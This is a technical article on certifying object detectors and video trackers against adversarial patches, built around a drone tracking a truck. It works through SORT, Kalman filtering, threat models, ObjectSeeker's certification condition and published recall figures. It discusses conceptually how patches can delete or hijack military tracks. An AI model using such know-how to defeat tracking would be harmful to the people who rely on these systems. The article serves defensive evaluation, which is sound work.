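# Extending certified patch robustness from single images to video and multi-frame tracking

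## How trackers work and what a patch certificate promises

An adversarial patch is a bounded region of an image whose pixels an attacker controls completely, usually created by printing a pattern and fixing it to an object. Object detectors, the neural networks that draw labelled boxes around the objects in an image, can miss an object that carries such a patch, and sometimes one near it. Certified patch robustness is the branch of machine-learning security that tries to prove that no patch in a stated set can cause such a miss. Most of its published results concern single images, and the proofs do not automatically extend to the video used for tracking.

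Suppose a drone's camera has followed a truck along a road for half a minute, and the truck has a printed panel bolted to its roof. The operator's screen shows a box around the truck, an identity number and a speed. The operator wants to know whether this is still the same truck, and whether the track will still exist in ten seconds if the panel is an adversarial patch. The manufacturer replies that the detector has certified robustness on a standard image benchmark. How far the operator can rely on that certificate depends on how the system builds a track and what exactly the certificate covers.

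### From boxes to a track

Most systems of this kind use tracking by detection, which Adžemović (2025), in *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking*, describes as still the dominant approach. A detector processes each frame on its own. A second program then links the boxes across frames into tracks, a track being the running estimate of one object's identity, position and velocity. The plainest linking program in wide use is SORT, which Bewley, Ge and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking*. Many later trackers are elaborations of it, and its loop is short enough to give in full. For every frame:

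1. The detector returns boxes with confidence scores, and the program keeps those above a threshold (50% in the original).
2. For each existing track, a Kalman filter predicts where the box should be now.
3. The program compares every predicted box with every detected box by intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of two boxes divided by the area they jointly cover. It picks the one-to-one assignment with the best total overlap and rejects any pair below a minimum. This step is association.
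4. The filter corrects each matched track with its detection. An unmatched track keeps its bare prediction.
5. An unmatched detection starts a candidate track, and the program deletes any track that has gone unmatched for too long.

The Kalman filter is a method for combining a prediction with a noisy measurement. SORT's version holds seven numbers per track: the two coordinates of the box's centre, its area, its aspect ratio, and the rates of change of the first three. It assumes constant velocity from one frame to the next. For the horizontal coordinate alone, with position p and velocity v, the prediction is p̂ = p + v. The filter also carries a variance P for that prediction, which grows with every frame that passes without a measurement. When a detection arrives at position z, with an assumed noise variance σ², the new estimate is

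p_new = p̂ + K(z − p̂), where K = P / (P + σ²).

If the prediction is pixel 104, the detection is at 110, and both variances are 4, then K is one half and the estimate moves to 107. If σ² is 12 instead, the estimate moves only to 105.5. The correction also changes the velocity estimate, so one displaced box shifts the predictions for later frames. Engineers tune σ² to the quality of the detector. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual range as 0.01 to 10, which is wide enough that two trackers with the same code can behave quite differently.

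Without a detection, the tracker can't correct its prediction, and the track coasts on its last estimated velocity. A velocity error of one pixel per frame grows to a position error of 59 pixels after 59 missed frames, which can be more than the width of a small target.

A tracker creates a track only after detections in H consecutive frames, which filters out momentary false alarms. It deletes the track after R consecutive frames without a matched detection, so the track can survive momentary misses. H is called the hit count and R the reserved age. Jia and colleagues, whose paper shaped later work on attacking trackers, used H = 6 and R = 60 for video at 30 frames per second. They also tested a pair of much smaller values, and SORT's default settings delete tracks even sooner.

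| Setting | H (frames) | R (frames) | Time to deletion at 30 frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues, main setting | 6 | 60 | 2 seconds |
| Jia and colleagues, second setting | 2 | 5 | 0.17 seconds |
| SORT defaults, as Adžemović gives them | 3 | 1 | 0.03 seconds |

The value R = 60 comes from *Online Multi-Object Tracking with Dual Matching Attention Networks* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2019), which set the two thresholds at 0.2 and 2 times the frame rate because those values scored well on the seven training videos of MOT16, a benchmark made up largely of pedestrians. Its tracker also had a different design. A separate program followed each target from frame to frame, and the tracker matched targets to detections only when that program became unreliable. Those results don't establish what R should be on a drone that follows trucks, and Jia and colleagues note that deployed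 driving systems tend to use smaller values. A guarantee worked out for R = 60 can fail completely at R = 5, so the first thing to ask a manufacturer for is the value of R its tracker uses.

A larger R is not necessarily safer either. Bewley and colleagues chose immediate deletion partly because constant velocity is a poor model of real motion. A track that coasts for two seconds may end up on the wrong stretch of road or on another vehicle.

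The tracker's heavy dependence on the detector matters most for the truck. *In Pursuit of Many*, a review by Bashar, Islam and colleagues (2022), traces the main failures of tracking by detection to missed or unstable detections, which break one trajectory into fragments or cause identities to switch between objects. A patch that hides an object causes such missed detections.

### The patch threat model for one image

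A threat model is the exact set of changes that the attacker may make. For patches on a single image, Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022), in *ObjectSeeker*, write it as

x′ = x ⊙ r + x″ ⊙ (1 − r).

Here x is the clean image, r is a grid of the same size with 0 inside the patch and 1 everywhere else, ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, and x″ is any image. The attacker can change pixels inside the patch to any values but cannot change the rest of the image. The list of permitted grids r determines the number, shape, size and possible positions of the patches.

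Xiang and colleagues sort the positions into three groups. An over-patch, such as the panel on the truck, has at least one pixel inside the object's box. A far-patch is more than a tenth of the image's height and width away from the object, and a close-patch is anything in between. They found that certifying an object against every position is equivalent to certifying it against over-patches, the hardest case.

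A certificate applies only to attacks in this set. A proof for one square patch covering 1% of the image also holds for a circle inside the square, because the attacker then controls only some of the same pixels. It does not cover two such patches, or one patch covering 2%. For aerial video, the size of the patch relative to the target is more useful than its percentage of the image, which can mislead when the target is far away. In a frame of 1920 by 1080 pixels, 1% is a square 144 pixels on a side, which would completely cover a truck that fills 100 by 50 pixels. Xiang and colleagues exclude patches that hide the whole object, because they leave nothing to detect.

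### Passing tests and having a proof

Most patch defences are supported by tests in which they withstood known attacks. Xiang and colleagues object that a stronger attack, designed with the defence in mind, can overturn a claim of robustness based on such tests. *CertMask* (2025), a certified defence for image classifiers, raises the same objection to what it calls empirical methods. Part of the problem is the number of possible patches. A patch of only 10 by 10 pixels in 8-bit colour has 256³⁰⁰ possible contents, roughly 10⁷²², so no set of tests can cover a noticeable share of them.

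A certificate is a proof that a stated property of the output holds for every attack in the threat model, including attacks by someone who knows every detail of the defence. Since the patch may contain anything, the proof has to rely on the pixels outside it. Masking defences do this by running the detector on copies of the image with different parts blanked out, so that at least one copy hides the whole patch.

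Tests are still useful alongside a proof, if only to catch mistakes in the code. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) proves its guarantee with theorems, then generates many patched versions of each sample to check whether any gets past the defense, which it calls a weaker criterion. The reverse error, reading a missing certificate as a successful attack, is also common. If the proof fails for some object, a working patch may or may not exist.

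The usual score for a certified detector is certified recall, the share of labelled objects in a test set for which the proof succeeds. Xiang and colleagues' certification procedure needs a clean image, the object's true box and the details of the patch, so they run it only to evaluate the defence. In the field the defence runs without it, and nothing on the operator's screen marks a frame as certified. The manufacturer can therefore quote a rate for images like those in the benchmark, but cannot certify the frame in front of the operator, which already has the panel in it.

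If the camera's image x′ differs from a clean image x only inside the patch, a certificate computed on x′ would also cover x, because changing only the patch turns x′ back into x. But Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) proved in *MRCert* that existing masking defences for image classifiers cannot certify a patched image when the patch has changed the undefended model's answer, even if the clean image had a certificate. Their own method overcomes this for some inputs and reaches 35.1% certified accuracy on patched images from ImageNet, a large set of photographs, with patches 16 pixels wide. These results apply to classifiers, which give one label per image, so a detector, which outputs a list of boxes, would need its own proof.

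### The right answer, or the right answer or an alarm

*CrossCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2024) defines two strengths of certificate for classifiers. Certified recovery means that the defended system gives the same output on every patched version x′ of a clean image x as it does on x. A recovery defence gives no systematic warning when an output is wrong. Certified detection means that the system raises a warning for every x′ on which the output differs. "Detection" here means detecting the attack, not detecting objects, and a certified-detection defence cannot restore the correct output.

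Both kinds of certificate exist for object detectors. ObjectSeeker offers recovery, meaning it always outputs a box that overlaps a certified object. The earlier DetectorGuard (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) offers certified detection, meaning it either finds part of a certified object or issues an alert.

For a single photograph, an alert is a decent outcome, since someone can look again. It is less useful for tracking because it contains no position, so the Kalman filter has no measurement to correct with. If the panel sets off the alert in every frame, the track coasts and is then dropped, even though the operator has been alerted. False alerts are also a problem. In Xiang and colleagues' comparison, DetectorGuard raised them on between 1.4% and 5.2% of clean images, depending on the base detector and the dataset. If video frames behaved like those photographs, a 30-frame-per-second video would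 produce between one false alert every two or three seconds and three every two seconds, and the operator would soon stop checking them.

Benchmarks for ordinary detectors use IoU to decide whether an object has been found. Xiang and colleagues instead certify intersection over area (IoA), the overlap of two boxes divided by the area of the first, which here is the true box. Suppose the truck's true box is 100 by 50 pixels, an area of 5,000. If the detected box is the same size but shifted sideways by 40 pixels, the two boxes overlap by 3,000 pixels and together cover 7,000, so the IoU is 0.43 and the IoA is 0.6. If the detected box is instead 200 by 100 pixels and contains the whole truck, the IoA rises to its maximum of 1, while the IoU falls to 0.25.

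IoA is a reasonable choice for a detector under attack, because a patch may leave only part of the object recognisable, but it is poorly suited to association. A tracker that requires an IoU of at least 0.3 would reject the large box even if it had predicted the truck's position exactly, so the frame would count as certified and the tracker would record a miss. ObjectSeeker's headline results use an even weaker criterion, any IoA above zero, which a box overlapping one corner of the truck would satisfy.

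### Why the operator needs more than one frame

Military sensing depends on many frames even without attacks. Measuring velocity takes at least two. A distant vehicle covers few pixels, passes behind trees and appears to change shape as the viewing angle changes. Deciding whether to keep following it or hand it over to another sensor depends on tracking that particular vehicle over minutes. The closest published work is on surveillance cameras. Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026) survey that literature in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* and conclude that per-frame benchmarks alone cannot establish how robust such a system is. An attack that hides a person in one frame may achieve little if the tracker recovers the person's identity, and an attack that looks modest can do more damage if its effect persists.

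The share of certified frames does not by itself determine whether a track survives. A frame is certified if there is a proof that the detector finds the target in it, and an uncertified gap is a run of frames without such a proof. Ten seconds of video at 30 frames per second contain 300 frames. If 80% of them are certified, 60 are not. If those 60 are spread evenly, each gap is a single frame, which would hardly affect a tracker with R = 60. If they are consecutive, they form a gap just long enough for the tracker to delete the track.

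The frames in which a panel on a truck might work probably come in a block. A persistent patch, one that stays on the target through all or most frames, changes its appearance with range, angle and light, and these change slowly. Jia and colleagues argued in 2019 that hiding an object long enough to delete its track would take success in 60 consecutive frames, a rate above 98%, and that no existing attack came near it. That argument is no longer safe to rely on. *AdvSerial* (2026), a study of pedestrian detectors on fixed cameras, reports long unbroken runs of missed detections in simulated video, which broke the links between frames in common trackers. Memory inside the tracker helps only up to a point. *See No Evil* (2025) tested a tracker that keeps eight frames of history and found it resilient to brief interference but not to persistent interference.

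A tracker can also keep a track that is wrong. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) studied drones that follow a person and hold their distance by keeping the box the same size on screen. A printed pattern on the target made the box shrink, and the drones, including commercial models, flew closer than they should have. The tracker never lost the target, and a certificate that some box overlaps the target would have held throughout. Attacks on association, known as tracker hijacking, also leave an active track that no longer follows its object.

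So the manufacturer's reply does not answer the operator, because it covers one image at a time, allows a loose box, and leaves out everything after the detector. In November 2025, *CertMask* still listed certified defences for video models as future work.

A better reply has to start with a threat model that specifies what the panel may do from frame to frame and which properties of the track must survive it. The next step is to certify the detector frame by frame and calculate whether the gaps are short enough for the tracker's H and R. Where the gaps are too long, pooling evidence from several frames may close some of them. Association needs its own protection, and networks that take in several frames at once need different proof methods because they have no separate per-frame output to certify. It makes sense to test the whole system and tell the operator what it guarantees about the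 truck only after these steps.

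## Stating what the attacker may do across frames and what must survive

A tracking guarantee defines the set of videos the attacker can produce and states a property of the tracker's output that holds for every video in that set. If the manufacturer leaves either part vague, its proof may be correct but still not apply to the truck.

Let x₁, …, xₙ be the clean video, the frames the camera would have recorded if the truck had carried no panel. Ten seconds at 30 frames per second gives n = 300. Let x′₁, …, x′ₙ be the frames that reach the detector. A threat model for video specifies which x′ the attacker can make from x.

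### Four attackers

The free-patch attacker starts afresh in every frame. In frame t the detector receives

x′ₜ = xₜ ⊙ rₜ + qₜ ⊙ (1 − rₜ),

where rₜ is any permitted grid, with 0 inside the patch and 1 elsewhere, and qₜ is any image. This is the single-image threat model repeated n times, with nothing to link one frame to the next. A video screen on the truck's roof would come close to it, although a screen can't jump from the roof to the bonnet.

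A printed panel can do much less. The fixed-panel attacker chooses one pattern q and one place on the truck before the video starts, and has no further say:

x′ₜ = xₜ ⊙ r(θₜ) + T(q, θₜ) ⊙ (1 − r(θₜ)).

θₜ stands for the viewing conditions in frame t, and T maps the printed pattern to pixels under those conditions. The pattern q has no subscript because it is the same in every frame. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) measured where a fixed patch keeps working as the camera moves around it. Their θ consists of the camera's orientation, its position relative to the object, and the zoom and centring of the lens. For a truck outdoors, θ would also include light and weather, and the claim has to give a range for each.

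The k-of-n attacker can alter at most k of the n frames and chooses which ones. This model suits brief interference or a patch that only passes through the view. The claim must also state whether the attacker controls a patch in those frames or the whole image.

The average-budget attacker can alter every frame, subject to

(1/n) Σ d(xₜ, x′ₜ) ≤ ε,

where d measures the size of a change, for example as the ordinary Euclidean distance between two lists of pixel values. Kumar, Sadasivan and Feizi (2023), in *Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window*, use this limit for streams such as speech and motion-sensor data. Because it applies only to the average, the attacker can leave most frames alone and spend the budget at a critical moment, such as a car's approach to a stop sign.

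### Which certificates carry over

If one attacker can produce every video that another can, a proof of robustness against the first also holds against the second. Kumar and colleagues prove their certificate against an attacker who can alter a data item again each time the model reads it, then use this rule to extend it to an attacker who can alter the item only once.

The rule is reversed for attacks. If an attack succeeds with a printed panel, a free-patch attacker could succeed too, but the converse doesn't necessarily hold. Jia and colleagues computed a separate patch for each frame they attacked, so their tracker-hijacking results show that the tracker is fragile but don't establish that one unchanging panel could do the same.

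A proof against free patches also covers the fixed panel if the permitted regions contain the panel's whole image in every frame, because T(q, θₜ) is then one of the images that qₜ could be. If the defence is deterministic, the proof also holds against an attacker who watches the tracker's internal state, because it already covers every sequence of patches within those regions.

When k is less than n, a k-of-n proof does not cover a panel that is always in view. If k is 30 and the panel appears in all 300 frames, the attack is outside the threat model from the 31st frame on, however weak the pattern is. Raising k to 300 covers the panel, but the proof must then hold against a free-patch attacker.

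The average budget fits patches badly for a different reason. A panel of 40 by 40 pixels has 4,800 colour values, so if these are scaled from 0 to 1, it can change the frame by a Euclidean distance of up to √4,800, about 69. A budget of 69 per frame would allow the panel in every frame, but it would also let the attacker shift every colour value in a 1920 by 1080 frame by 7 levels out of 255, and the proof would have to hold against that too. With a budget of 6.9, the attacker could still use the full panel in 30 of 300 frames, and those frames could be consecutive.

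In the table, each row is a proof and each column is an attacker that it might cover.

| Proof against | Free patch | Fixed panel | k of n frames | Average budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free patch | Yes | Yes, if the permitted regions contain the panel's whole image | Yes, if the altered frames differ only inside a permitted patch | No |
| Fixed panel | No | Yes | No | No |
| k of n frames | Only if k = n | Only if the panel is in view in at most k frames | Yes | No |
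| Average budget | Only if ε allows a full patch in every frame | Only if ε allows the panel's largest change in every frame | Only if ε allows k fully altered frames | Yes |

A panel on a truck can be modelled as either a free patch or a fixed panel. The free patch is the safer assumption but is harder to certify against. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that their certificates are over-conservative for physical patches, because they allow any pixel values and ignore the limits of printing and lighting. This excess grows with the number of frames. In ten seconds of video, a free patch of 40 by 40 pixels gives the attacker 1.44 million values to choose, whereas a printed panel at that resolution gives 4,800. Varghese, Wicker and Lomuscio (2026), in *Hybrid Robustness Verification for Spatio-Temporal Neural Networks*, exploit this gap for networks that take several frames as input by requiring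 linked pixels to change by the same amount.

### How a panel's image changes

The difficulty with the fixed panel is that a proof relying on T is only as reliable as T's description of what the camera records. A common shortcut, warping a flat picture of the patch and pasting it into the frame, can be badly wrong. Yuan and Zhang attached printed patches to objects such as signs and books, photographed them, and compared the effect on an image classifier with two predictions. For views from under a metre away and more than 45 degrees off-centre, the real patch worked in 0.19% of photographs. The flat warp predicted about 60%, and placing the patch in a 3D reconstruction of the scene predicted none.

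The reconstruction was less accurate farther away. In nearly face-on views beyond three metres, it predicted 42% when the true figure was 25%. A drone views trucks from hundreds of metres, so neither method provides a T that is safe to use in a proof. The errors mostly made the patch look more effective than it was, but that hardly matters for a certificate, because if T is wrong, the image the camera records may not be in the set at all.

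A free-patch proof avoids T, but its region must still cover the panel in every frame. Perspective and rotation change the panel's outline from frame to frame. If the certification uses upright squares, a panel turned by 45 degrees needs a square 1.41 times as wide. Motion blur spreads the panel over neighbouring pixels. A branch in front of the panel does not invalidate the proof, since the attacker then controls fewer pixels, but it may hide so much of the truck that the detector would miss the truck even without an attack.

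Light and compression are harder to handle because they can spread the panel's influence well outside its outline. A bright panel can make the camera reduce the exposure of the whole frame. Video compression works in blocks, copies material from earlier frames and divides a limited amount of data, so a detailed panel can lower image quality elsewhere. A margin around the panel helps with blur, but no fixed-width margin covers these effects. It is cleaner to fix the exposure, run the detector on frames before compression, and state both conditions in the claim.

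Even a modest margin lets the attacker control much more of a small target. Adding eight pixels on every side expands a panel of 40 by 40 pixels to 56 by 56. If the truck's box is 100 by 50 pixels, the share of the box that the attacker may control rises from 32% to 56%.

### Patches that the attacker can switch on

*TPatch* (Zhu, Ji and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated a printed patch that stays harmless until the attacker uses a signal aimed at the camera to blur the image in a particular way. In the best result from outdoor tests with a real vehicle, the patch hid an object for 150 consecutive frames. At R = 60, 60 such frames would be enough to delete a track.

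This patch falls outside the fixed-panel model because the attacker now controls part of θₜ. It also falls outside the free-patch model because the blur changes pixels across the whole frame, so x′ₜ no longer equals xₜ outside the patch. A certificate computed on the sharp frame therefore does not apply. The manufacturer can either prove the property for blurred versions of the clean frames too, or shield the camera and explicitly exclude such signals.

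A screen or a heated panel raises no such problem if it alters only its own pixels, because a free-patch proof already allows the patch's content to change at any time. The k-of-n model doesn't suit a patch that is on only some of the time, because the attacker decides how long it stays on and nothing limits k. Dela Cruz and colleagues want benchmarks to specify whether a patch is always or only conditionally active, and they warn that a system can look stable under passive observation and fail once someone activates the patch. The operator's half minute of steady tracking is therefore no evidence that tracking will hold for the next ten seconds.

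### A budget in metres instead of pixels

Scale is the change that most directly breaks a certificate written for photographs. In the pinhole model of a camera, which Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, apply to stop signs, an object of real size L at distance D appears with size s, where

L / D = s / f, so s = fL / D,

and f is the focal length, here measured in pixels. Halving the distance doubles the width and height, and so quadruples the area.

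Suppose f is 8,000 pixels, the truck measures 5 by 2.5 metres from above, and the panel is 2 metres square. The drone looks directly at the panel, and the certificate allows one square patch covering up to 1% of a 1920 by 1080 frame, or 144 pixels on a side.

| Range | Panel width | Panel's share of the frame | Panel's share of the truck's box | Within the 1% budget? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 m | 40 pixels | 0.08% | 32% | Yes |
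| 200 m | 80 pixels | 0.31% | 32% | Yes |
| 100 m | 160 pixels | 1.23% | 32% | No |

The panel outgrows the budget at about 111 metres. If the drone closes in at 20 metres per second from 400 metres, this happens after a little over 14 seconds, and every later frame is uncertified. Two seconds after that, at 71 metres, 60 frames have gone uncertified. Zooming in has the same effect as flying closer. If an operator doubles the focal length at 200 metres to get a better look at the truck, the panel immediately falls outside the certificate's threat model.

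The same budget is too large at long range. Beyond about 278 metres, a 1% square can cover the whole truck, so no detector could be certified against it. Small objects cause the same problem in photographs. Xiang and colleagues found that 47.2% of the objects in COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, are smaller than a 1% patch. In this example, a certificate against 1% patches is therefore both possible and sufficient only between 111 and 278 metres.

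The better budget is the panel's size in metres, converted to pixels in each frame using the range and focal length. The budget then stays at 32% of the truck's box, apart from the margin, and the threat model is the same in every frame.

### What must survive

The claim must also state which property survives the attack. The table lists five properties, ordered roughly by how much of the system a proof has to cover. This is not strictly an order of logical strength, since a track can survive frames in which the detector misses the truck.

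| Property | Exact condition | What the proof must cover |
|---|---|---|
| Detected in this frame | Some output box overlaps the truck's true box by a stated amount | The detector |
| Track not deleted | No run of R frames passes without a matched detection | The detector over many frames, association, and the deletion rule |
| Identity kept | The track that follows the truck in frame 1 still exists in frame n and has matched only the truck's boxes | All of the above, with nearby objects and any network that compares appearances |
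| Position error bounded | In every frame the track's centre is within e pixels of the truck's centre | All of the above, with the Kalman filter, the errors in the boxes, and a limit on the truck's acceleration |
| No false track created | The tracker never creates a track where there is no object | The detector's false boxes, association, and the creation rule, for patches anywhere in view |

Detection in a single frame can be a poor predictor of what the system does. Wang and colleagues tested published attacks on stop signs by filming printed signs and feeding the measured detection rates into a simulated self-driving car. The most effective attack hid the sign in 71.2% of frames overall, yet the car stopped in time in every run because it was already tracking the sign when it had to brake. After they redesigned the attacks around the distances that matter for braking, the car failed to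 stop in about 70% of runs on average, up from zero. A per-frame score would have overstated the danger of the original attacks and was little help in predicting how much worse the redesigned ones would be.

The claim also needs a premise about the clean video, as their figures show. At 20 to 25 metres, the YOLOv2 detector missed the patched sign in 99.9% of frames, but it missed the ordinary sign in 100%. To account for this, Yuan and Zhang subtract the failures that occur without a patch. For a proof, the simplest approach is to consider only videos in which the system follows the truck when there is no panel, and to report how many videos this excludes.

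"Track not deleted" is a weak requirement, because a hijacked track also survives, whether it has moved to another vehicle or to a false box that the patch has created beside the truck. In Jia and colleagues' tests, one attacked frame was sometimes enough to make a track drift away from its object and persist until R frames had passed. Requiring the track's identity to stay with the same object rules this out but makes the proof harder. Some trackers match objects by appearance as well as position, using a second neural network whose input also includes the panel, so a proof about the detector alone does not cover those matches.

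A bound on the position error has to account for the Kalman filter. In *Reliability Validation of Learning Enabled Vehicle Tracking*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2020) tested a system that tracks vehicles in wide-area aerial imagery with several neural networks and Kalman filters. The other components absorbed some of the networks' errors, but the whole system also showed uncertainty that analyzing the networks alone could not determine. *Formal Verification of Robustness and Resilience of Learning-Enabled State Estimation Systems* (2020) uses verification algorithms to check the robustness and resilience of a tracker of this kind. The failures they found led to a more robust design with runtime monitors or several filters working jointly. Of these results, this one is closest to the operator's problem because it deals with the track itself and with vehicles seen from the air.

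The absence of false tracks is separate from the other four, because a tracker that outputs nothing never creates a false track, while a detector that fills the screen with boxes can have perfect certified recall. Xiang and colleagues certify only against hiding, and they suggest an empirical filter, without a proof, for attackers who also want to create false boxes. The switched patch of Zhu and colleagues could also make a detector report an object that wasn't there in up to 86.4% of 150 consecutive frames, and a tracker with H = 6 starts a track after only six in a row. An attacker can create a false track without touching the truck, so the permitted regions have to include the roadside and every other vehicle.

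### A claim written out in full

The claim below covers the free-patch attacker, with the patch size in metres, and requires the track to keep its identity. It also includes values for H and R because they vary between systems. Wang and colleagues took R = 6 from Baidu's driving system Apollo and R = 5 from Autoware.AI, another driving system. The settings in the claim are examples, and p stands for the result the manufacturer would have to supply.

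The claim covers detector version A and tracker version B, with H = 6, R = 60 and a minimum IoU of 0.3 for association. The camera records 1920 by 1080 pixels at 30 frames per second with fixed exposure, and the detector reads the frames before compression. The test set contains 1,000 clips, each 300 frames long, showing a truck without a panel at ranges from 100 to 400 metres. The claim covers only the clips in which the system follows the truck from the first frame to the last, and the manufacturer reports their number. In every frame the attacker controls all pixels in one region and no others. The region is no larger than the image of a flat panel 2 metres square at the truck's range in that frame, widened by 8 pixels on every side, and its centre may lie anywhere in the truck's box. The attacker knows the whole system and may choose a new position and new content in every frame. For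 p% of the covered clips, the manufacturer has proved that, whatever such an attacker does, the track that follows the truck in frame 1 still exists in frame 300, and every detection matched to it on the way overlaps the truck's true box with an IoU of at least 0.3. The claim does not cover a second patch, a patch centred outside the truck's box, a signal that disturbs the camera, a change of exposure, the accuracy of the reported position or speed, or the creation of false tracks. The figure p is a share of recorded clips, not the probability that the system will keep following a particular truck.

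## Certifying the detector one frame at a time

Every property in the truck's claim depends on the detector finding the truck in enough frames, so the first step is a proof for a single frame. The main published method is ObjectSeeker, by Xiang and colleagues. Like other masking defences, it runs the detector on copies of the image with different parts blanked out and combines the results in a way the attacker can't exploit.

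### How ObjectSeeker processes a frame

ObjectSeeker divides the image with k evenly spaced vertical lines and k evenly spaced horizontal lines. For each line, it makes two copies of the image and blanks out a different side of the line in each, which produces 4k masked copies. Xiang and colleagues set k to 30, which gives 120 copies. In a frame of 1920 by 1080 pixels, the vertical lines would be 62 pixels apart and the horizontal lines 35.

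1. An ordinary detector runs on the untouched frame. Its outputs are the base boxes, and the patch may have corrupted any of them.
2. The same detector runs on every masked copy. Its outputs are the masked boxes.
3. The defence deletes a masked box if some base box of the same class covers more than a share τ of it. The default τ is 0.6.
4. It groups the remaining masked boxes that overlap heavily and replaces each group with one box that covers them all.
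5. The output is the base boxes plus the merged boxes.

On a clean frame, the base box around the truck covers most of the masked boxes around parts of the truck, so step 3 deletes them and the output is much like an ordinary detector's. Average precision, the usual score for accuracy on clean images, drops from 94.3% to 92.9% on PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs with 20 classes of object. When a patch hides the truck in the full frame, there is no base box, so step 3 keeps the masked boxes.

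None of these steps uses the patch's size, shape or position. Any line that doesn't cross the patch yields one copy without any of the patch. That copy may not contain enough of the truck to detect, which is the main difficulty for small targets.

### The certification loop

To certify an object, Xiang and colleagues start from the clean image, the object's true box b_gt and the list of permitted patch regions. For each region, the loop goes through the masks that cover it completely, runs the detector on those masked copies, and looks for a box b_m of the right class that satisfies

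(|b_m|·τ − |b_m \ b_gt|) / |b_gt| > T.

Here |b| is the area of a box, b_m \ b_gt is the part of the masked box that lies outside the true box, and T is the share of the object that the final box must cover. Each region needs only one such box, but if any region has none, the object is not certified.

The condition is sufficient because, whichever region the attacker uses, the loop has found a mask that covers it. With that mask on, the attacked image and the clean image are identical, so the detector outputs the same b_m for both. If b_m survives the filter in step 3, merging can only enlarge it, so the final box covers at least as much of the truck as b_m did. If the filter deletes b_m, then some base box, possibly planted by the attacker, covers more than a fraction τ of b_m's area. At most |b_m \ b_gt| of that overlap can lie outside the truck, so more than |b_m|·τ − |b_m \ b_gt| of it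 lies on the truck. Base boxes always stay in the output, so the output still contains a box that overlaps the truck by more than this amount.

With the truck's true box at 100 by 50 pixels, an area of 5,000, and τ at 0.6, the condition works out like this:

| Masked box | Area | Area outside the truck | Left side of the condition | Certified at T = 0? | Certified at T = 0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
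| Exactly the truck | 5,000 | 0 | 0.60 | Yes | Yes |
| 40 by 50, all on the truck | 2,000 | 0 | 0.24 | Yes | Yes |
| 40 by 50, with 10 columns off the truck | 2,000 | 500 | 0.14 | Yes | No |
| 300 by 100, with the truck at its left end | 30,000 | 25,000 | −1.40 | No | No |

The masked box in the last row contains the whole truck, but an attacker could plant a base box over the empty 200 by 100 pixels on its right side. The base box would cover two thirds of the masked box, so the filter would delete the masked box, which is the only one that touched the truck.

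The left side of the condition also equals τ times the area on the truck, minus (1 − τ) times the area off it, all divided by |b_gt|, so it can never exceed τ. With the default setting, no object can be certified for a T of 0.6 or more, however good the detector is. Increasing τ raises this limit but also produces more duplicate boxes on clean frames.

The loop takes less computation than it seems to, because the masked copies of the clean image don't depend on where the patch is. The same 120 detector runs can be used for every position, and the rest is arithmetic on boxes. In the truck's claim, the patch's centre can be at any of 5,000 pixels, which is easy to check. Two patches are much harder because an image of 600 by 1,000 pixels has more than 10¹¹ pairs of positions. Xiang and colleagues therefore checked only a sample of pairs, on 200 images, with two patches of 0.5% each. The loop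 succeeded for 5.1% of objects when the patches could lie on the object. Because it skipped most of the pairs, that figure is an estimate and doesn't prove that any particular object is robust.

### How many objects it certifies

The figures below are for one square patch covering 1% of the image, with T = 0 and YOLOR, a fast single-pass detector, as the base detector. KITTI is a set of images from a car's camera. Xiang and colleagues tuned each system to find 80% of the objects in clean images (60% for COCO) before measuring certified recall.

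| Test set | Defence | Far-patch | Close-patch | Over-patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | ObjectSeeker | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% |
| VOC | DetectorGuard | 32.7% | 25.1% | 12.0% |
| COCO | ObjectSeeker | 41.5% | 28.8% | 15.5% |
| COCO | DetectorGuard | 13.7% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| KITTI | ObjectSeeker | 82.3% | 48.9% | 10.3% |
| KITTI | DetectorGuard | 24.2% | 8.3% | 0.7% |

Only the last column applies to the truck's panel. On KITTI, the dataset closest to vehicle tracking, nine in ten objects have no certificate against an over-patch. A manufacturer could truthfully quote 82.3% from the same row, but that figure comes from a column that doesn't apply to the panel.

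ObjectSeeker's figures include certifying the object's class, which DetectorGuard cannot do. Without the class requirement, ObjectSeeker's over-patch rate on VOC rises to 21.5%. Switching to a larger two-stage detector (Mask R-CNN with a Swin Transformer) matters about as much, with an over-patch rate of 22.5% on VOC but only 11.7% on COCO.

The far-patch rate on KITTI is higher than the 80% of objects that the detector finds in clean images because it uses T = 0, the loose criterion that makes certified boxes unreliable for association. The ordinary score requires an IoU above 0.5. Averaged over the range of T, certified recall on VOC is 34.5% for far-patches and 4.35% for over-patches. If far-patch recall stayed at 58.9% up to the ceiling of T = 0.6 and were zero above it, the average would be close to the observed 34.5%. The same calculation for over-patches gives 10.8%, far above the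 observed 4.35%, so most over-patch certificates are for boxes that cover only a small part of the object. Xiang and colleagues also built a version that certifies an IoU of 0.5. It reached 48.3% on VOC but works only against far-patches.

As the patch grows from 1% to 10% of the image, the over-patch rate gradually falls, while the other two rates barely change. The patch's shape has little effect. For rectangles of equal area with aspect ratios from 16:1 to 1:16, the over-patch rate stayed between 16.8% and 21.3%. Larger objects do better throughout, as would be expected if what matters is the patch's size relative to the object.

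DetectorGuard, by Xiang and Mittal, runs a second network beside the ordinary detector to map where objects seem to be. Each of this network's outputs depends on a window of only 33 by 33 pixels, so a small patch can corrupt only a limited number of them. If p is the patch's width, r the window's width and s the step between windows, the patch can corrupt at most (p + r − 1)/s outputs in each direction, rounded up. For a 32-pixel patch and a step of 8, that is 8 out of 48. The system raises an alert if the map shows a cluster of likely object locations that matches none of the detector's boxes.

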